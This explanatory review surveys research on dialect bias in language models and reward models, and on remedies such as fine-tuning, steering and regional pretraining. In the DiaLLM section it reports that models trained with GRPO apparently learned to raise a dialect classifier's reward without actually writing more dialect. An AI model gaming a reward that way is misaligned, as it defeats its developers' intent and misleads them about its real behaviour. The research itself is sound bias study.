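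Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever" in one word or part of a word. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", generally scored higher than tokens found only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate". But "Calculate" is a strange answer in any dialect. The SAE-only tokens come partly from textbook problems, so the scores may reflect how poorly those words answer the question more than how the models treat AAE.

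### Why the results differ

Mire's team converted the replies, whereas Yang changed only the question. Reward models influence training through differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. If a question in African American English lowers the score of every answer, right or wrong, by 0.4, those differences stay the same. Yang did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so the shifts in score do not show whether training would be harmed. Mire's accuracy test compared better and worse replies, so it is stronger evidence of harm.

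The texts also differ in that Yang's questions came from AAE speakers, while Mire's replies came from a program whose respellings can look like typing errors. One converted reply contains "uploat" for "upload". In an earlier check, AAE speakers rated such respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the penalty may therefore be for apparent misspellings, which a reward model might reasonably score lower in a chatbot's reply.

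Mire and colleagues also compared scores for 2,365 human-written AAE texts and their SAE versions, and the consistent penalty disappeared. Nine models scored the AAE texts higher, six scored the SAE texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. This looks more like Yang's result. But the texts were mostly tweets, and the researchers had to leave the prompt empty, which is far from how reward models are normally used.

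The two studies also have no reward model in common. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models favour phrasing typical of particular families of language models, so a reward model's training data and base model can affect which style it scores highly. For example, Yang found that a reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored answers 0.41 higher after SAE questions, while one built on the post-trained version scored them 0.19 higher after AAE questions. A penalty in one reward model is therefore weak evidence of the same penalty in another.

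Even a biased reward model may not produce an equally biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model used to train a chatbot called Starling scored almost every other country lower than the United States, but the chatbot did not seem to pick up this preference. One of Barnhart and colleagues' training methods used a reward model that, in tests by Mire's team, scored SAE replies 0.68 standard deviations higher than AAE ones, yet the chatbot's covert stereotypes hardly changed. Neither result rules out an effect on the dialect the chatbot writes in, which is where a preference for SAE replies would be most likely to show.

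### What a controlled training experiment would need

Barnhart and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of dialect in post-training, because they changed the dialect of the preference data but kept the base model and training method the same. But their AAE came from a language model, and they measured only the trained model's associations with adjectives and jobs. They also did not vary the dialect of the example answers or the people who rated the replies. A fuller experiment would start with several copies of one base model, preferably one with public pretraining data. The supervised stage would differ only in its example answers, which would be in SAE for some copies and partly in AAE for others. The preference stage would vary separately, with AAE speakers rating the comparisons for some copies and the usual raters rating the same comparisons for others. Another copy would need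 equally long training on data unrelated to dialect, to show the effect of extra training alone.

The researchers would have to test each copy after every stage, using AAE written by speakers and, as a control, SAE texts with a similar amount of misspelling. Painter and colleagues trained three model families on 18 varieties of English and found that pretraining and the supervised stage mostly determined benchmark scores, while preference training changed the models' writing in ways the benchmarks missed. The tests should therefore cover loss, judgements of speakers and the chatbot's own replies as well as benchmark accuracy. Each version would need several training runs, because two runs with the same data can give different results.

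Barnhart's work shows that a university team can do preference training on a model with 8 billion parameters, so a small version of this experiment is feasible. Its results might not hold for the largest commercial models, but the companies that build them could run the same tests on the versions they save during post-training.

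## Trials of remedies

Ordinary post-training does not reliably remove dialect bias, so researchers have tried remedies aimed directly at it. Changing only the prompt takes the fewest resources, while changing the training data would take the most.

### Telling a model to ignore dialect

Kondapally and colleagues added two sentences to a prompt asking Llama 3.1 8B to rate tweets. They told the model that people can express the same meaning in different dialects and instructed it, "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation." The instruction narrowed the gap between AAE and SAE ratings for some traits, and in some cases it worked better than retraining the model.

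The researchers still consider the remedy unreliable because the result depends on the exact wording and varies from run to run. They also describe the results inconsistently. The main text reports less bias in side-by-side comparisons, but the chart caption describes small, mixed changes that often don't appear in those comparisons.

Random variation could easily produce such a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The team asked every question five times, and by their measure the model scored only 5% to 27% of tweets consistently, depending on the trait and dialect, compared with 37% to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. An instruction might therefore have a steadier effect on a more consistent model. Either way, someone has to think of adding the instruction, which a recruiter who has never considered dialect bias won't do.

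### Training for equal scores

The same team also retrained Llama 3.1 8B by *counterfactual fairness fine-tuning*. A model is counterfactually fair if its answer stays the same when only the signs of a person's group change. Earlier researchers trained models on pairs of texts made by swapping words such as "gay" and "straight". Kondapally and colleagues used pairs of tweets, one in SAE and one in AAE.

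The original model first rated the SAE version of each tweet on its own. The team then trained the model to give those scores to both versions. If $s_0$ is a score from the original model and $s$ a score from the retrained one, the goal for tweet pair $i$ and trait $t$ is

$$s(\text{AAE}_i, t) = s(\text{SAE}_i, t) = s_0(\text{SAE}_i, t)$$

To measure how far a model is from equal scores, they average the size of the difference over all $N$ pairs, ignoring its direction:

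$$\text{gap}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s(\text{SAE}_i,t) - s(\text{AAE}_i,t)\right|$$

A model that rates half the AAE tweets one point too high and the other half one point too low has an average difference of zero but a gap of one point.

The tweet beginning "He up stairs right now" shows what the rule does. The last column is only an illustration, because the tweet's published scores come from a side-by-side comparison, whereas the training used separate ratings.

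| Trait | SAE tweet | AAE tweet | Target for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Unsophistication | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Articulation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Sophistication | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Laziness | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Aggression | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The two versions have equal scores on the other six traits, so the average gap for this pair is 11/12, or 0.92 points. Perfect training would reduce it to zero. But the AAE tweet had the better score for aggression, and the rule would make that score worse. Kondapally and colleagues chose the SAE scores as targets because the models rate SAE tweets less negatively overall, and they stress that they do not regard SAE as the norm.

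They retrained the model with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Apart from a scaling factor, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$, the correction needs only 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. Training took an hour.

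The table shows what happened to the difference between the dialects, measured by Cohen's d.

| Traits | Tweets rated separately | Tweets rated side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence, laziness, unsophistication, stupidity, calmness, politeness | smaller | larger |
| Aggression, rudeness, determination, sophistication | larger | smaller |
| Intelligence, articulation | larger | larger |

No trait improved in both set-ups. The table follows the team's detailed results, where they report that half of the traits improved in separate ratings but name only three. The other three, stupidity, calmness and politeness, are inferred by ruling out the traits that got worse. But the team's introduction lists intelligence, sophistication and articulation among the improvements, so it is uncertain which traits improved.

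The failure to carry over is not very surprising. Each training example contained one tweet and one set of scores, so the model was not trained to compare two people. When both versions appear together, the differences between them are easy to detect, and what the model learned from single tweets may not apply.

Some of the apparent failures may come from the measurements. The model refused to rate about 40% of single tweets before retraining, but only 3% of those in SAE and 5% of those in AAE afterwards. The later results therefore include many tweets that the original model would not rate. Cohen's d also depends on how much the differences vary. If the average difference falls from 0.4 to 0.3 points while the standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.4, d rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the scores are closer together.

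Equal scores are also not always the right goal, because the SAE versions sometimes correct the spelling or remove a slur as well as changing the dialect. A model trained to rate such pairs identically learns to overlook slurs and misspellings too, which would be a serious flaw in a tool for finding abuse. Pairs that differ only in grammar would avoid this. Kondapally and colleagues accept that matching scores may hide a bias without removing its source, and that fairness to AAE speakers involves more than similar scores.

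### Steering compared with other methods

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compares steering hidden states with other remedies on the same six models. One, *context-aware decoding*, gives the preceding text more influence on the choice of the next word. Another uses LoRA to fine-tune the models on continuations in the same dialect as the preceding text. The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the published results.

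| Method | Chose AAE after AAE text (%) | Chose SAE after SAE text (%) | Same sentiment label for both versions of a tweet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38 | 84 | 69 |
| Context-aware decoding | 43 | 84 | 71 |
| LoRA | 48 | 83 | 72 |
| Steering | 60 | 83 | 77 |

Steering had the largest effect on all six models, and prompting, with or without examples, did worse on every measure of bias. Steering changed accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics questions by at most 2.5 percentage points. But the steered models still chose the SAE continuation 40% of the time after AAE text, and they labelled the sentiment of nearly a quarter of the tweets differently depending on the dialect. The researchers developed the steering method themselves, and a LoRA specialist might have got better results with LoRA.

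Three native speakers of AAE compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the ordinary one 10% of the time. They found the steered text exaggerated in 5% of cases and the ordinary text in 35%. This is encouraging, since exaggeration is a common complaint about chatbots that imitate AAE. However, all three speakers belonged to the research team, and continuing someone's tweet is different from replying to that person as a chatbot.

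Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, so only the company that runs a closed chatbot can steer it. The method can also do harm, because reversing the direction can push a model further towards SAE.

### Modules and extra training text

Before chatbots, researchers mainly wanted software that could classify dialect text as accurately as standard text. One approach, *augmentation*, adds dialect copies of the training examples with their original labels. The copies are often made by rules like those of Multi-VALUE. Augmentation can lower accuracy on SAE. Other researchers left the model unchanged and trained a small add-on module, or *adapter*, to handle dialect. Painter and colleagues list TADA and HyperLoRA, both from 2023, and LoRDD, from 2025, as examples. A more recent project combined LoRA with a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses different specialised modules depending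 on the input. All of these methods help a model process dialect input, but none teaches it to write dialect.

Painter and colleagues tried to do both with DiaLLM. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. The tokens covered 18 varieties, including Nigerian, Indian, Jamaican and Hong Kong English. They then put one group of models through ordinary post-training. For another group, they used Multi-VALUE to convert the example answers into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

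The next table shows how extra pretraining and a supervised stage with ordinary answers affected understanding. The tests are standard language tasks and a version of them in AAE, which was not one of the team's target varieties.

| Model | Before: SAE / AAE (%) | Gap | After: SAE / AAE (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 / 56.1 | 12.3 | 64.0 / 65.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 / 43.2 | 9.7 | 49.3 / 43.8 | 5.5 |
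| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 / 52.8 | 10.0 | 50.8 / 43.7 | 7.1 |

The gap between SAE and AAE scores shrank in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at AAE. Llama's gap narrowed mostly because its SAE score fell. Gemma got worse at both dialects, so a developer who looked only at the gap would wrongly count it as a success.

Training Llama on dialect answers made its writing more dialectal in two of three varieties. For each variety, two people familiar with it compared the dialect-trained version's answers to casual questions with the standard chatbot's. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained version more dialectal in 87% of comparisons for Northern British English and 84% for Indian English, but only 48% for Australian English. Painter and colleagues call the difference between handling dialect and producing it the "robustness–generation gap".

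Rewarding dialect proved harder than showing examples of it. The team trained a classifier to estimate the probability $p_i$ that a text contains each of a list of dialect features, and calculated a dialect score from these:

$$\phi = \log\left(1 + \sum_i p_i\right)$$

A text scores 1.39 if the classifier is certain that it contains three dialect features, and 2.30 if it is certain of nine. This score made up 80% of the reward, and closeness in meaning to a reference answer made up the rest. The reward therefore favours packing in features whether or not a speaker would use them together. Of the three forms of preference training that the team tried, GRPO raised the dialect score most, but people and a judging model rated its answers the least dialectal. In Llama and Qwen it also produced the fewest visible dialect features, which suggests that these models had learned to raise the classifier's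 score without writing more dialect.

A model's output can also sound dialectal without sounding right. One model trained for Northern British English wrote of advice that would "align with me core values", and one trained for Indian English wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Both contain features that linguists have recorded, but many speakers would probably take them for mockery or mistakes. The annotators judged which answer was more dialectal, not which one they would rather receive.

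### Teaching a model to recognise varieties

Oh and colleagues illustrate the problem with misidentifying a language variety using the example of a shopping assistant that receives a request for red pants. The word "pants" means trousers to an American customer but underwear to a British one.

To create training data, language models first collected regional words and spellings, which linguists who were native speakers then checked. A model wrote conversations in Standard American English (SAE) around these words, and each conversation was then converted into eight other varieties: Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. The linguists listed features separately for users and chatbots, which kept the chatbot's side restrained.

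Checks by speakers were necessary even for widely spoken varieties. The models changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" in Australian English, where "eggplant" is correct, and often used British spelling for Philippine English, which follows American conventions. A model trained on the unchecked data would learn these mistakes.

Training on the data made small models much better at the team's own tests. On conversations with a single exchange, it raised accuracy from about 30% to about 90%, while the best models without this training averaged about 70%. No regional word used to create a test conversation appeared in the training conversations, so memorising a list of words cannot explain the gain. The models may still have learned patterns produced by the conversion process.

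A test on real text supports this suspicion. When Qwen3 8B had to choose which of nine varieties a passage from the International Corpus of English belonged to, training raised its accuracy from 39% to 58%. This gain is substantial but far smaller than the one on generated conversations.

The other task, which the researchers use as a stand-in for writing, asks the model to choose the reply in the right variety from several candidates. Training on this task also improved recognition, by 16 to 20 percentage points on single exchanges, but training on recognition alone lowered the score for choosing replies by about 11 points. Choosing a good reply is easier than writing one, so these results do not show that the trained models would write convincing Irish or Nigerian English.

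### Rebalancing the original data

Nayeem and Rafiei recommend changes at every stage of building a model, including the choice of training text, the filters, the tokenizer and the post-training data, but they have not tested these changes. Asking a chatbot for British English is much easier but does not reliably override its default to American English.

The arithmetic of rebalancing differs greatly between varieties. To raise a variety's share of a corpus from $s$ to $t$ without changing anything else, a developer has to repeat its texts, or find new ones, by a factor of

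$$k = \frac{t(1-s)}{s(1-t)}$$

If British forms make up a quarter of a corpus, oversampling them by a factor of 3 would bring them level with American forms. By Deas and colleagues' count, AAE made up about 0.007% of the original RedPajama corpus, so reaching even 1% would take a factor of 144. A model trained on the same few texts that many times would be likely to memorise them, and many of them are not AAE. In the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, AAE's share is 0.18%, so reaching 1% would take a factor of only 5.6. Loosening the filters would therefore be a sensible first step for a dialect.

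A new tokenizer is harder to test. Yang changed only how already trained models split text, so any benefit from training with a better tokenizer from the start is still unmeasured.

Researchers have also tried adding text after the main pretraining, which is cheaper. DiaLLM is one example, and Painter and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which extra pretraining narrowed dialect gaps in Québec French with little loss on general benchmarks. For Spanish, *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (2026) compared a translation model's output before and after further training. The researchers translated Spanish sentences into English and had the model translate them back. With Castilian training, the share of translations containing *vosotros*, the informal plural "you" of Spain, rose from 7% to 18%, compared with 21% in the original sentences. With Latin American training,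 the share containing Latin American vocabulary rose from 7% to 12%, compared with 16% in the originals. The researchers acknowledge that this test favours the retrained versions.

Standard tests can penalise adapting a model to a regional variety. Translation benchmarks compare a model's output with a reference translation, and the Spanish references in a widely used set lean slightly towards Latin American vocabulary. A model version adapted to Castilian Spanish lost points partly because it used words from Spain, as intended.

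### Models built for a region

Latam-GPT, led by Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), is the most prominent attempt to correct Latin America's underrepresentation in language models. It launched in February 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Linna (2026), in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, describes its aim as countering linguistic bias and cultural limitations. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that about 60 institutions in 15 countries took part. Its backers say that Spanish makes up about 4% of large models' training data and Portuguese about 2%.

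Latam-GPT is Llama 3.1 70B with further pretraining on 300 billion tokens, many of them from Latin American countries. DiaLLM used one 15,000th as much text. Evidence of how the added training affected regional Spanish is hard to find, but researchers could easily test it by comparing Latam-GPT with the original Llama. They could ask both models Kawasaki's questions about vocabulary in 21 countries, then have both reply to ordinary messages from Santiago or Bogotá.

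Results for other regional models are mixed. AMALIA writes European Portuguese by default. PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models on the questions about Latin American culture in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). Those questions test knowledge rather than language, so PatagonIA may still write better Chilean Spanish. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a Spanish model for computer security, built with Latin American sources, and uses 100 prompts to measure their effect. All three models tested scored zero because the program looked for the prompts under the wrong label in the file.

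### Recognition, privacy and choice

A chatbot that adapts to its users has to infer where they come from or which group they belong to. Painter and colleagues warn that others could misuse dialect-sensitive models to make these inferences. Better dialect recognition might also strengthen prejudice. In the matched-guise experiments, larger models predicted AAE better but had stronger stereotypes about its speakers. Painter's and Oh's teams measured recognition, writing and benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether their training also strengthened stereotypes. Painter's team has published its models, so other researchers could check by running the matched-guise test on them before and after training.

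Some researchers avoid these problems by translating AAE into SAE before the model processes it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that this erases the dialect and leaves the bias in place. The objection matters more for some tasks than others. A hidden translation might help a user who mainly needs the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but it would remove the voice a user chose for a song or a message to a friend. Black users have told researchers that such corrections hurt.

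Painter and colleagues argue that everyone should have the option of replies in their own variety, though not everyone needs them. Their method would need a separate version of the model for each variety, which would be expensive. Steering and small modules would be cheaper, because a company could keep one model and switch the addition on for users who request it. This setting would help people who talk to a chatbot themselves, but not job applicants, who have no control over the software an employer uses to judge their applications.
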